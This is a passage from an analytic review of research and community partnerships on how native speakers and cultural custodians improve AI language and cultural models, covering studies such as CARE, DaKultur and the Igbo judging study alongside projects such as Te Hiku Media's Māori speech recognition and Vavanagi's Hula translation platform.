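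Custodians will remain more useful where little is written down and where outsiders can't recognise a mistake. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), for which educators in Hawai'i helped design tools to audit AI, notes that auditors without the relevant cultural knowledge often miss harms. It also reports that models mistranslate traditional Hawaiian stories and leave out the ʻokina, a letter that marks a catch in the throat. A future model may make neither mistake and no longer need teachers to correct its spelling, but a company would still need permission to train it on stories that a family had recorded for its own use.

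## Experiments with data and judgements from local people

Only a community can give permission, but researchers can measure what its members add to a model's performance. They can train one copy of a model on material from local people and another on something else, or compare local people's judgements of a model's answers with software's. The choice of comparison matters. If the second copy gets no extra training, the one trained on local material may well do better, but researchers would learn little from that about who should supply the material.

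### Training on local preferences and local text

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) trained models on native speakers' preferences. They assembled 3,490 questions on Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, mostly from existing datasets. Native speakers wrote 646 of them, on manners and everyday life, after searching social media for posts about culture shock. Nine models answered every question, and native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10.

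The researchers then paired the best and worst answers to each question and used these pairs to train four models with 7–9 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation. This method makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The researchers tested the models on 150 further questions per culture, and GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 10 by comparing them with human reference answers.

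Guo and colleagues also trained the same models on other preference data. They used translations of UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, two synthetic English datasets on general subjects, and HelpSteer3, which contains human preferences on general subjects. They also applied MAPO, a method that takes its preferences from a model, to CARE's own questions. The table gives the average change in score across the four models, compared with no extra training.

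| Source of the preferences | Questions | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers (CARE) | Cultural | +0.45 | +0.48 | +0.22 |
| A model (MAPO) | Cultural | +0.41 | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| Synthetic (UltraFeedback) | General | +0.34 | +0.08 | Not tested |
| Synthetic (OpenOrca) | General | +0.15 | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| People (HelpSteer3) | General | Not tested | −0.25 | −0.04 |

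Native speakers' preferences produced the largest gains, but these were modest, at half a point out of ten. Guo and colleagues stress that CARE beat datasets 3–17 times its size. In Chinese, however, CARE and UltraFeedback were close in size (1,513 training questions and about 1,700 pairs). CARE still scored 0.4 points higher, so the amount of data can't explain its advantage there. The difference in subject could explain it, because CARE's questions are about culture and UltraFeedback's are not.

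The topic of the questions seems to have mattered more than who chose between the answers. HelpSteer3, which contains people's preferences on general questions, slightly lowered the scores, although it was also smaller than CARE. MAPO, which used a model's preferences on cultural questions, raised the scores by about 70% as much as native speakers' ratings did. But native speakers had selected or written those questions, so MAPO still depended on their work.

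In one experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Guo and colleagues varied which culture the questions were about but kept the amount of data and the kind of judge the same. Adding pairs about the local culture raised scores on that culture from 4.69 to 4.87 for Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 for Arabic. A mixture of local and foreign questions worked best. This is good evidence that local subject matter helps, but the experiment doesn't test whether native speakers are better judges than other people.

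Preferences also do little for a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. Mistral-7B's score on Chinese cultural entities, such as particular foods and places, fell from 3.03 to 2.43 after training. Training on additional text in the language helped far more. Three of the models had versions further trained on Japanese text, which scored 1.1–3.1 points higher on Japanese culture than the originals. Training these versions on CARE then added only 0.1–0.4 points.

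A Danish study also found a large effect from training on text in the language. For *DaKultur*, Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot (2025) had 63 people write prompts that required knowledge of Danish culture, such as what people do with a 25-year-old who is single. The participants accepted or rejected 1,038 answers from three models based on Llama 2. They accepted 42.4% of the answers from the model with extra training on Danish text, compared with 13.9% and 15.0% for the two models whose only Danish training consisted of translated instructions. They usually rejected answers because a fact was wrong or incomplete, and hardly ever because the Danish was bad.

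Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that native data can more than double acceptance, and that translated data is not enough. The gap is too large to be chance, but the models were trained on different amounts of data. All three were trained on translated instructions, and the best one was also trained on a Danish collection of 13.6 billion words, according to *SnakModel* (2024). A fair test of native against translated text would train another model on 13.6 billion words of text translated into Danish. The experiment does show that a model can learn considerable cultural knowledge from ordinary Danish text that nobody selected for its cultural authority.

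A dataset can also be based on local people's views but contain little that they wrote. *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey of 205 people in Sri Lanka, which identified 40 values that most respondents endorsed. The researchers then used GPT-5-Mini to turn news articles into about 150,000 short scenarios, each illustrating one of the values, and Google Translate to put them into Sinhala. Three Sri Lankan annotators checked 100 of the labels and 100 of the scenarios. The researchers trained models on 120,000 of these examples, mixed with 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala.

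The test asked which of two statements was justifiable, with "both" and "neither" as further options. It had 1,000 items in English and Sinhala.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all parameters trained | 61.0% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, small added set of parameters trained | 64.5% | 73.6% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, small added set of parameters trained | 73.4% | 56.9% |

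Before training, 18.2% of the smallest model's outputs were not valid answers. If those counted as errors, it was right in about 75% of its valid answers, so roughly half of its 25-point gain may come from learning to answer in the required format. Muthugala and colleagues did not test a model trained only on the general Sinhala instructions, so the survey's contribution is unknown. Gemma-4-31B, a larger model without this training, scored 95.3%.

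The list of values may also be less local than its name suggests, since it includes health, determination and generosity, which people in most countries would endorse. Telling the models to answer from a Sri Lankan or a universal point of view made little difference. The survey included Tamil speakers, but the training data and the test have no Tamil version.

### Local judges and automated ones

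Local people can also judge a model they did not help train. This takes time, so researchers often use a second language model as the judge. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of judge. Igbo is a language of southern Nigeria with about 30 million speakers. The paper's 296 questions cover subjects such as kinship, food, burial and proverbs. One is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces.

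Eight models answered 59 of the questions in two to four sentences, with the instructions and questions in English, Igbo or a mixture. A native-speaking linguist gave 1,415 answers a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each of four criteria. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the eight models, scored the answers of the other seven. The table covers the 1,238 answers that both judges scored. The last column gives weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

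| Criterion | Linguist's average | Gemini's average | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural accuracy | 0.054 | 0.574 | 0.11 |
| Depth of cultural detail | 0.054 | 0.510 | 0.10 |
| Quality of the language | 1.494 | 1.580 | 0.83 |
| Fit to the situation | 0.767 | 1.560 | 0.26 |

The linguist gave the models less than 3% of the available marks for cultural accuracy, while Gemini gave them 29%. The two judges largely agreed about grammar and fluency. A developer who relied on Gemini would know whether the Igbo was grammatical and fluent, but would greatly overestimate how much of the content was culturally accurate.

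Uzor and colleagues also asked the same questions in multiple-choice form. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini's figures were 97.2% and 26.0%. Most models were no more culturally accurate when they answered in English, so a poor command of Igbo was not the main problem.

These gaps depend on one linguist's scores. Annotators had to choose the lower score when in doubt, and a second linguist might have applied that rule less strictly. The linguist also gave every answer the same score for depth as for accuracy. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate answer can't have real depth, but a short, accurate answer should score higher for accuracy than for depth. Having two more linguists score a few hundred of the answers would show how much of the disagreement was due to Gemini.

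Automated judges have done better in other studies. In Guo and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) reports correlations of 0.7–0.9 for stories in Indonesian, Chinese and Arabic. For stories in English, the correlations were at best moderate and sometimes negative, and the human raters also agreed less with each other.

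Gemini ranked the Igbo answers on fit to the situation much as the linguist did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But its scores averaged 0.79 points higher and matched the linguist's exactly only 22% of the time. Such a judge could identify the best model and still overrate all of them.

Reference answers may explain part of the difference between the studies. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o a person's answer to compare with each response, while Uzor and colleagues do not say whether Gemini had one. Researchers could give Gemini the correct Igbo answers and have it rescore the same responses. If its scores then matched the linguist's, local experts could write the answers once, and developers could test each new model without consulting them again.

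### Stereotypes that earlier lists lacked

An automated judge can only score the questions it receives, and local people may think of questions that outsiders would miss. This matters when developers use lists of stereotypes to check whether a model repeats them. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023) describes SPICE, a collection for which students at public universities across India wrote down stereotypes they knew.

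Earlier methods, which started from dictionaries or used a language model, together covered about 27 identity terms. The students' answers added about 500. Some stereotypes were specific to one region. For example, only respondents in suburban South India linked the Mangala caste with barbering. A model could repeat that stereotype and still pass a test based on the earlier lists.

The difference is large, but the method changed as well as the participants. SPICE let people name any group, and an open question tends to produce more names than a fixed list, whoever answers it. A fairer comparison would ask the students and a current language model the same open question, then have other Indians check both sets of answers. The number of terms is also an imperfect measure, since one stereotype that affects millions of people may matter more than dozens of obscure ones.

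Bagheri Nezhad similarly concludes from HESEIA, a dataset designed with schools in Latin America, and SAFARI, another community dataset, that designing a test with local people changed which stereotypes, harms and everyday situations it included. This is a stronger argument for local involvement than a higher score would be, because a benchmark that leaves out a harm gives developers no reason to fix that harm.

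### Training without local partners

Developers can also use material that requires no partnership, such as published survey answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, used answers to the World Values Survey. They divided respondents in China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They then asked models, 100 times per group, to answer as a member of that group and rate how important God was in their life on a scale from 1 to 10.

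For each group, they measured the distance between the people's answers and the model's:

W = (1/9) × Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|, summed over k = 1 to 9

F(k) is the share of answers at or below k. If everyone in a group answers 10 and the model always answers 7, the two shares differ by 1 at k = 7, 8 and 9, so the distance is 3/9, or 0.33. Identical distributions have a distance of 0.

Czolgowski and Iyasele trained two models, each on the five groups it matched worst. The training examples came from those groups' answers to other survey questions, none about religion. Bielik-11B, a Polish model, matched American groups worst, and training on 1,180 examples reduced the average distance by 16.8%. Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, matched Chinese groups worst, and training on 1,003 examples increased the average distance by 13.9%, although this change was not statistically significant after correction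 for multiple tests.

As a side effect of the successful training, Bielik's distance from the Chinese groups rose by an average of 50.2%, while its distance from the Slovak groups fell by 10.4%. The model had apparently learned to give more religious answers for every group, which suited Slovaks but not most Chinese people. The training examples also contained only each group's most common answer, so they gave the model no information about disagreement within a group.

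Because the test used a single survey question, it can't show how well the method works in general. A developer could avoid some of the side effects by training a separate version for each culture. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that an earlier method, CultureLLM, does this with reworded survey questions and improved performance on tasks such as detecting offensive language. They also cite an experiment in which English data reflecting Japanese moral norms worked better than Japanese data reflecting Western norms. Like the comparisons in CARE, this result suggests that the content of the data matters more than its form.

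Other methods have a language model write the cultural material. CultureSPA trains a model on cultural examples that the model generated, and CulFiT uses synthetic critiques in several languages. Bagheri Nezhad considers both promising, but there is no shared test for comparing them with CARE. MAPO provides the closest estimate of how well a model's own judgements can replace those of native speakers. The model's judgements produced about 70% of the gain that native speakers' judgements did, using questions that native speakers had prepared.

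Synthetic material can also repeat a model's mistakes. Guo and colleagues found overgeneralised statements in existing datasets, such as that people in China commonly drink soup after the main dish. A native speaker could correct that in seconds. The cheapest good method may therefore be for a model to write the examples and local people to check them, provided they check far more than the few hundred items that annotators reviewed for LKValues.

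### Native speakers and custodians

None of these studies compares custodians with other local people. The nine native speakers who created CARE's ratings included university students, whom the researchers paid $18 an hour. DaKultur recruited mainly through universities, LKValues used online volunteers for its survey, and SPICE relied on students. These participants were qualified because they knew the language and had lived in the culture. *TALES* (2025), a study of how models represent Indian cultures in stories, calls such annotators "experts" for that reason. A cultural custodian also needs the community's recognition, and these experiments do not show whether that improves the data.

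The Igbo study came closest to having community approval. Native speakers from two states reviewed every question, and the team revised or removed any that the speakers disagreed on. But Uzor and colleagues had no unreviewed set of questions to compare with the reviewed one.

Custodians are most likely to add something where ordinary speakers are unsure. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers whether they knew the answers to CARE's questions without looking them up. The speakers said they knew 90–100% of the answers about everyday matters that locals take for granted. For questions about language, proverbs and slang, the figure was 56% in Chinese, 23% in Japanese and 20% in Arabic. An elder may therefore be a much better judge of an old proverb than a student, though no more reliable on what time people eat dinner.

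The best source on some everyday customs may be someone who has moved away. Guo and colleagues had students abroad write many of their questions because people often notice a habit only when others don't share it. They also found that web searches about social norms gave better results in English than in the local languages. One example was whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers start. Local people rarely need to write that down, and a custodian might not think to mention it.

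### An experiment with three arms

To measure what custodians add, researchers could train three copies of one model, each on a different set of examples, with one set written by custodians, one by ordinary native speakers and one by a language model. A fourth copy, with no extra training, would be the baseline. Igbo would suit this experiment because it has millions of speakers and the models that Uzor and colleagues tested performed poorly on Igbo customs.

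In the first round, all three sets should use the same questions and the same format. CARE's results suggest that the choice of questions matters at least as much as the judgements, so each group should write its own questions in a second round. If custodians did better only in the second round, their main contribution would be their choice of questions.

The experiment should compare the sets at equal size and again at equal cost. If an example cost $20 from a custodian, $5 from an ordinary speaker and 5 cents from a model, a budget of $20,000 would buy 1,000, 4,000 or 400,000 examples. The custodians' examples might produce the best model at equal size, while the speakers' larger set produced the best model for the same money.

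Igbo speakers who did not help write the examples should judge the answers, without knowing which model produced them. They should differ in age and come from different places, and several should judge each answer. If the judges were all colleagues of the custodians, they might prefer the custodians' version of a custom to an equally common one. A separate group of custodians could judge the answers about ritual and proverbs, because ordinary speakers may not recognise mistakes in them.

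The test would also need about 1,600 independent answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 55%. DaKultur had about 350 per model, enough to detect a threefold difference, but the difference between custodians and ordinary speakers could well be smaller.

Even a large experiment could cover only what custodians are willing to share. If they declined to describe a burial rite, the researchers should leave it out of all three sets and the test. Otherwise ordinary speakers or the language model might supply what the custodians had withheld, and the model trained on the custodians' set would score worse because they had followed their community's rules.

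## Reports from partnerships with language communities

Several communities have built language technology or helped others build it. Reports on their projects show who made the decisions and why, details that experiments usually leave out. But the builders write most of these reports, and people whose project went badly have less reason to write one.

| Project | Who set the goal | Latest reported state |
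|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media's Māori speech recognition | A broadcaster belonging to five tribes | In use |
| Vavanagi, a translation platform for Hula | Members of the Hula community | Text collected, no model yet |
| Masakhane's machine translation | A network of African researchers | Datasets and tests for over 30 languages |
| Speech recognition for Australian Aboriginal English | Google | Design published in 2025 |
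| Māori place names on Google's voice platform | Google, Vodafone and the Māori Language Commission | Failed after 2017; a related project began in 2026 |
| A synthetic voice in a Māori dialect | A university researcher | Built, but not released to the public |

### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs jointly to five Māori tribes. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) traces the station's technical work to a May 2013 meeting where elders and other native speakers backed a move into digital technology. They also confirmed the station's mission to spread the Māori spoken in the Far North, not just Māori in general.

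The station had thousands of hours of recordings, many of them interviews with elders, and 84% of the tribes' members lived elsewhere and could use them only online. Staff wanted to publish transcripts, but typing them by hand was slow, so they turned to speech recognition. To train a first model, they asked the public to read sentences aloud. Mahelona and Jones (2020), in *Indigenous ASR*, report that this produced more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. The station credits the trust it had built with Māori communities, though a company that paid people to read might also have collected a lot of speech.

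Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), all from Te Hiku, describe the later work in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*. The word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. Over the same period, the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and the engineers adopted a newer kind of network. Either change could have improved a system built by outsiders too.

The stronger evidence for the partnership comes from a model that the team decided not to release. In the Far North, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", while other speakers pronounce it like an "f". *Whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo* there, but the spelling is the same everywhere. Earlier versions of the model had learned this. A new version lowered the overall error rate and fixed a fault that lost text when the speaker changed. But the language specialists who read its transcripts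 found that it had turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

An average can hide such a fault. Suppose a test contains 1,000 words and the old model gets 100 wrong. The new model corrects 30 of those errors but misspells 20 Far North words that the old one got right. The error rate falls from 10% to 9%, but the new model is much worse for the people it is meant to serve.

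Te Hiku does not put a model into use until the language specialists are satisfied, so they could insist on more work. The new version also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can mark tense, but the specialists would have accepted this because the sentences were still grammatical.

The team suspected that the 930 hours of English it had added had caused the fault, since English speakers who say "h" usually write "h". It then added about 90 hours of Māori with a wide range of regional speech and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. The fault disappeared and the error rate fell further. The team made both additions together, so the result does not show which one worked, or whether the English recordings had caused the fault.

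An engineer who knew no Māori would probably have released the faulty model. A separate error rate for Far North speakers would also have revealed the problem, but somebody had to know that the dialect needed its own test. Once that test exists, software can run it on every new version. So the specialists' knowledge matters most when they decide what to test, as when Indian students added stereotypes to earlier lists.

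### Te Hiku's accuracy, licence and costs

Reports often give Te Hiku's accuracy as 92%. Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* gives this figure on the website of NVIDIA, which supplied the software. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) adds a figure of 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024) applies the 92% to transcription, pronunciation feedback and synthetic speech, although these tasks need different measures.

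*Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) cites Time magazine for the claim that Te Hiku's system outperforms those of large technology companies. That may well have been true in 2024. To check whether it still is, researchers would have to run Te Hiku's model and the best current general systems on the same recordings and report results separately for each dialect.

Te Hiku's staff object to some general systems for reasons that greater accuracy would not address. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) criticise a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. They ask where the developers of such systems got their Indigenous data and who gave them the right to use it (quoted in Willison, 2023).

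Te Hiku calls itself a guardian of its recordings, not their owner, and its licence requires any benefit from them to return to the people they came from. Kukutai (2024) reports in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that outsiders who want to use Te Hiku's speech tools must sign a legally binding agreement not to use them for surveillance or tracking, for building their own collections of Māori language, or for mining Māori data.

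The agreement binds only those who sign it. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, so Te Hiku can keep a company out of its archive but may be unable to stop that company from training on Māori speech found elsewhere. The restrictions also make it harder to check scientific results, because Te Hiku does not release its Māori data openly and outside researchers need its permission to use the same recordings.

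Te Hiku has also had to accept conditions from others. RNZ, the public broadcaster, agreed to share recordings from its archive only if nobody made money from the access and the material had already been broadcast (RNZ, 2024). The agreement also provides for a review of how well the tools handle dialects and old names, so RNZ can learn whether they transcribe its recordings properly.

This work was expensive. According to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch 'Rongo' To Support The Correct Pronunciation*, a government ministry awarded Te Hiku NZ$13 million in 2019 for a seven-year project called Papa Reo. That is nearly NZ$1.9 million a year, although the project aims to cover other languages as well as Māori. By 2024, eleven people were working on Te Hiku's data science. Two full-time staff could not have done the same work in three years, so a global cost estimate based on partnerships of that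 size would be far too low for speech recognition of this kind.

Waatea News' *Te reo Māori boosted by AI?* (2025) reports that the work has continued with a million-dollar project with the University of Auckland to build a tool that coaches learners on pronunciation as they speak. The tool suits the goal the elders set, because learners who sound more like native speakers help to pass on the language, which a perfect transcript may not do.

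### Vavanagi

Hula is a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a platform that grew out of a WhatsApp group where members discussed their language. The group wanted to know whether AI could speed up a long-running translation of the Bible. Using AI for this would require English sentences paired with Hula translations, so a member with a technical background built a website to collect them, with help from AI coding tools.

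Members of the community wanted the Bible translation themselves. Outsiders might well have chosen a different goal, since Mager and colleagues advise caution with such translations. A company that avoided religious text out of respect would have overlooked the community's request.

An administrator loads English sentences, volunteers translate them, and reviewers approve each translation or send it back with comments. The four reviewers also run the WhatsApp group, so people who already had a role in the community decide what counts as good Hula. The designers added voice recording partly because some elders are not used to writing the language.

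By early 2026, 77 translators had produced 12,124 sentence pairs. They finished a first batch of 2,000 sentences in two weeks and a second batch of 1,500 in three days. Reviewers approved 91% of the sentences on the first attempt. Olewale and colleagues interpret this as agreement between translators and reviewers about quality, but the rate may also be high because the sentences were short, with a median of eight words, or because the reviewers were lenient. Other fluent speakers could test for leniency by checking a sample without seeing the reviewers' decisions.

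The technology cost less than US$20. Members who live in towns contribute to a fund that pays the translators, most of whom live in the village. The current rate is 0.10 kina per sentence, so the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina, or a few hundred US dollars. Individual contributions range from 10 to 100 kina, so a few dozen people could pay for it. These figures are low because they leave out most of the value of people's time, including the developer's.

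Nobody has trained a model on the translations yet, so the project does not show whether community control improves performance. The collection is also tiny, with roughly 100,000 words of Hula (at around eight words per sentence), whereas the best model in DaKultur had trained on billions of words of Danish.

Its content may be a more important limit. The translators choose the Hula words, but the English sentences determine the topics. A model could learn from these translations how to say "kettle" in Hula without learning anything about Hula weddings. Olewale and colleagues suggest that the platform could later collect oral histories, place names, songs and traditional knowledge, which would teach a model much more about the culture.

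The translations record how Hula is changing. They include words from Tok Pisin, a widely spoken language of Papua New Guinea, such as *ketolo* for "kettle" and *lamepa* for "lamp". The reviewers said that teenagers in the village often speak Tok Pisin to each other, even though they understand their parents' Hula. An outside expert looking for pure Hula might have removed the borrowed words, leaving a model with a version of the language that fewer people use.

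Olewale and colleagues also propose a five-level scale of community involvement, based on who starts a project, designs it, runs it and controls the data. They give Vavanagi the highest rating on all four and rate six other projects lower. They are rating their own work, but the rating seems fair because community members proposed, built and paid for the platform.

### Masakhane

A network of researchers can cover more languages than a single community. Masakhane has produced translation datasets and tests for over 30 African languages, according to Olewale and colleagues. Its 2020 paper on participatory machine translation has nearly 50 authors, an unusually large number for the field. Authorship can give credit to people who might elsewhere have been anonymous annotators. That credit can help them win research jobs and grants, but it does not make them custodians.

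Masakhane and Te Hiku differ over open data. Masakhane shares its datasets openly, which lets African researchers build on each other's work. Te Hiku argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology, so releasing everything would mainly help people who already have those resources. Both positions are reasonable, because Masakhane, a network that needs thousands of students to experiment with its data, has more to gain from openness than Te Hiku, a broadcaster with its own engineers.

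### Speech technology for Aboriginal English

About 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak Aboriginal English, a group of varieties with their own pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by Google and the University of Western Australia to improve speech recognition for these speakers. Hutchinson works at Google and co-wrote the 2024 paper with Smart, so the project is an example of how a company might follow that paper's advice.

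Google paid for the project and set its goal. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that Indigenous people therefore did not have full control. But the researchers asked Aboriginal scholars to join an advisory committee before securing the funding, and one of the paper's four authors, Glenys Collard, is Nyungar, from the south-west of Western Australia. Indigenous staff help design the prompts, manage the recording and check the transcripts.

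The contract is weaker than the list of participants suggests. The university's researchers negotiated a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property, but it commits the parties only to work together to agree on how far existing Australian protocols should apply. Even with this clause, an advisory committee has less power than Te Hiku's specialists, who can keep a model out of use.

Hutchinson and colleagues identify nine risks. Four concern the finished system:

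- Speakers may not want it, or may prefer to use standard English with machines.
- The recordings may not cover the full range of Aboriginal English.
- People may blame themselves when the system misunderstands them, and feel that their speech is wrong.
- The system may force their words into standard spellings that hide who they are.

The other five concern the project itself: damaging relationships with the community, failing to involve it, collecting recordings unsafely, ignoring the community's rights over data, and not crediting its expertise.

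Rodríguez Louro and Collard made their earlier recordings of Aboriginal English through yarning, an Indigenous form of storytelling and conversation. Yarning produces natural speech, but people also told stories about dispossession, trauma and suicide, and the researchers keep those recordings closed. They advised against yarning for a collection that Google would use and might eventually publish. Instead, an Indigenous-owned company designed prompts on general topics, and participants can record themselves at home. An Indigenous team will then remove any sensitive material.

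Local knowledge clearly changed the design here. The change may also make the recordings less representative, because people might speak more formally when answering prompts than they do among friends. A system trained without painful stories might struggle when someone describes an assault to a lawyer. The researchers could test for this with volunteers who agreed to have such speech transcribed but not published, if the committee approved.

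Local knowledge also exposed a problem with scoring. "Gadigal" and "Cadigal" are accepted spellings of the same people's name, while "Kukatja" and "Kukatj" are the names of two unrelated languages from places thousands of kilometres apart. The word error rate treats either difference as one wrong word. The character error rate, which counts letters, doesn't help:

| Correct transcript | System's output | Word error rate | Character error rate | Real mistake? |
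|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadigal | Cadigal | 100% | 1/7, or 14% | No |
| Kukatja | Kukatj | 100% | 1/7, or 14% | Yes |

The researchers plan to use a list of accepted spellings when calculating the word error rate, so that these spellings don't count as errors. They also plan to ask Aboriginal people how much an exact transcript matters to them. A company could use such a list for every later model, but it would need to keep consulting people as spellings changed.

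The 2025 paper describes the project's design, so it cannot show whether these choices made the system more accurate. The researchers could find out by training one model on these recordings and another on the same number of hours of speech collected in the usual way, then testing both on everyday Aboriginal English.

### A failed partnership over place names

In 2017, the Māori Language Commission, Google and the phone company Vodafone ran a campaign called "Say it Tika" (*tika* means "correct"). According to Waatea News (2022), it produced a list of more than 67,000 place names for an app to help people pronounce them. Google eventually told its partners that its voice platform could not recognise Māori, so it could not deliver the app.

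The project had a recognised language authority, public support and Google, one of the world's richest technology companies, but its partners apparently lacked an early test of whether the technology would work, or the power to make Google adapt it. Software also can't learn how people say names from a written list, whereas Te Hiku's campaign collected the speech that its model needed.

Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Waatea News that large technology companies are sometimes more interested in marketing. In 2024, Scoop reported his complaint that no proficient Māori speakers were involved in creating such companies' AI tools. Te Hiku builds competing tools, so Jones is not neutral. But his explanation fits the 2017 failure, since the Commission could supply expertise from outside but had no say over the voice platform.

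Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026) describes another attempt by the Commission, a new partnership to correct how the app pronounces the names of towns and cities across New Zealand. The Commission's chief executive welcomed it, saying that place names carry stories about history and people, and that correct pronunciation is the first step to exploring them.

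A fair test would have proficient speakers from each area rate the new pronunciations. It should include names in the Far North that begin with "wh", because a national standard might not match how local people say them. If the Commission preferred one pronunciation and a tribe another, Google would have to decide which legitimate authority to follow, or let users choose.

### A finished voice that its makers held back

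Sometimes a partnership mainly affects what happens after the technology works. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) announced a synthetic voice in the Māori dialect of Waikato and Maniapoto. The university said the voice was hard to distinguish from the original speaker's and expected it to be ready for use soon.

By May 2026, Te Taka Keegan, who supervised the work, had decided not to release the model publicly. According to Telkom University's page, Keegan was instead talking to the three tribes that the speaker, Katipa, is affiliated with, because guardianship "needs to sit with them" rather than with the university. A local company donated hosting and computing power for a year, so the tribes will eventually need another way to pay for them.

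The delay is a drawback for learners who want to hear the dialect. But anyone with the model could make a convincing copy of Katipa's voice say whatever they liked, so there is good reason to settle who controls the model first. An accuracy score would not reflect this benefit, because the model is the same whether the university or the tribes look after it.

### What would have happened without the partnerships

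These projects show that communities can build or direct language technology, and that they sometimes notice faults that engineers miss. How much worse the technology would have been without them is harder to tell. The place-name campaign offers a rough comparison, because Te Hiku built a Māori speech recogniser around the time that Google could not provide one. Google had far more money and engineers, so a lack of resources probably doesn't explain the difference. Te Hiku had a stronger reason to persist, because its purpose was the Māori language, which was only a small market for Google. However, Te Hiku also had a large archive, and the two organisations were not building the same product.

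These successes may be hard to repeat elsewhere. Kukutai points out that Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population, that tribes are a considerable economic and political force, and that an 1840 treaty upholds Māori authority over what they treasure. Vavanagi needed much less money, but it depended on one member with the skill and time to build it. A community without a government grant or a volunteer programmer might know its language just as well but have no way to use that knowledge.

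The projects also concern speech and translation more than the cultural knowledge of chatbots. The Far North "wh" is good evidence that attention to a dialect can prevent errors, but a model that spells *whakarongo* correctly may be unable to explain how to behave at a Māori funeral. To test cultural knowledge, Te Hiku's language specialists could write questions about local customs and judge a general model's answers before and after training on material the tribes agreed to share. Comparing these with answers from a third version, trained on the same amount of public Māori text, would show whether the tribes' material added something the model could not easily have learned elsewhere.
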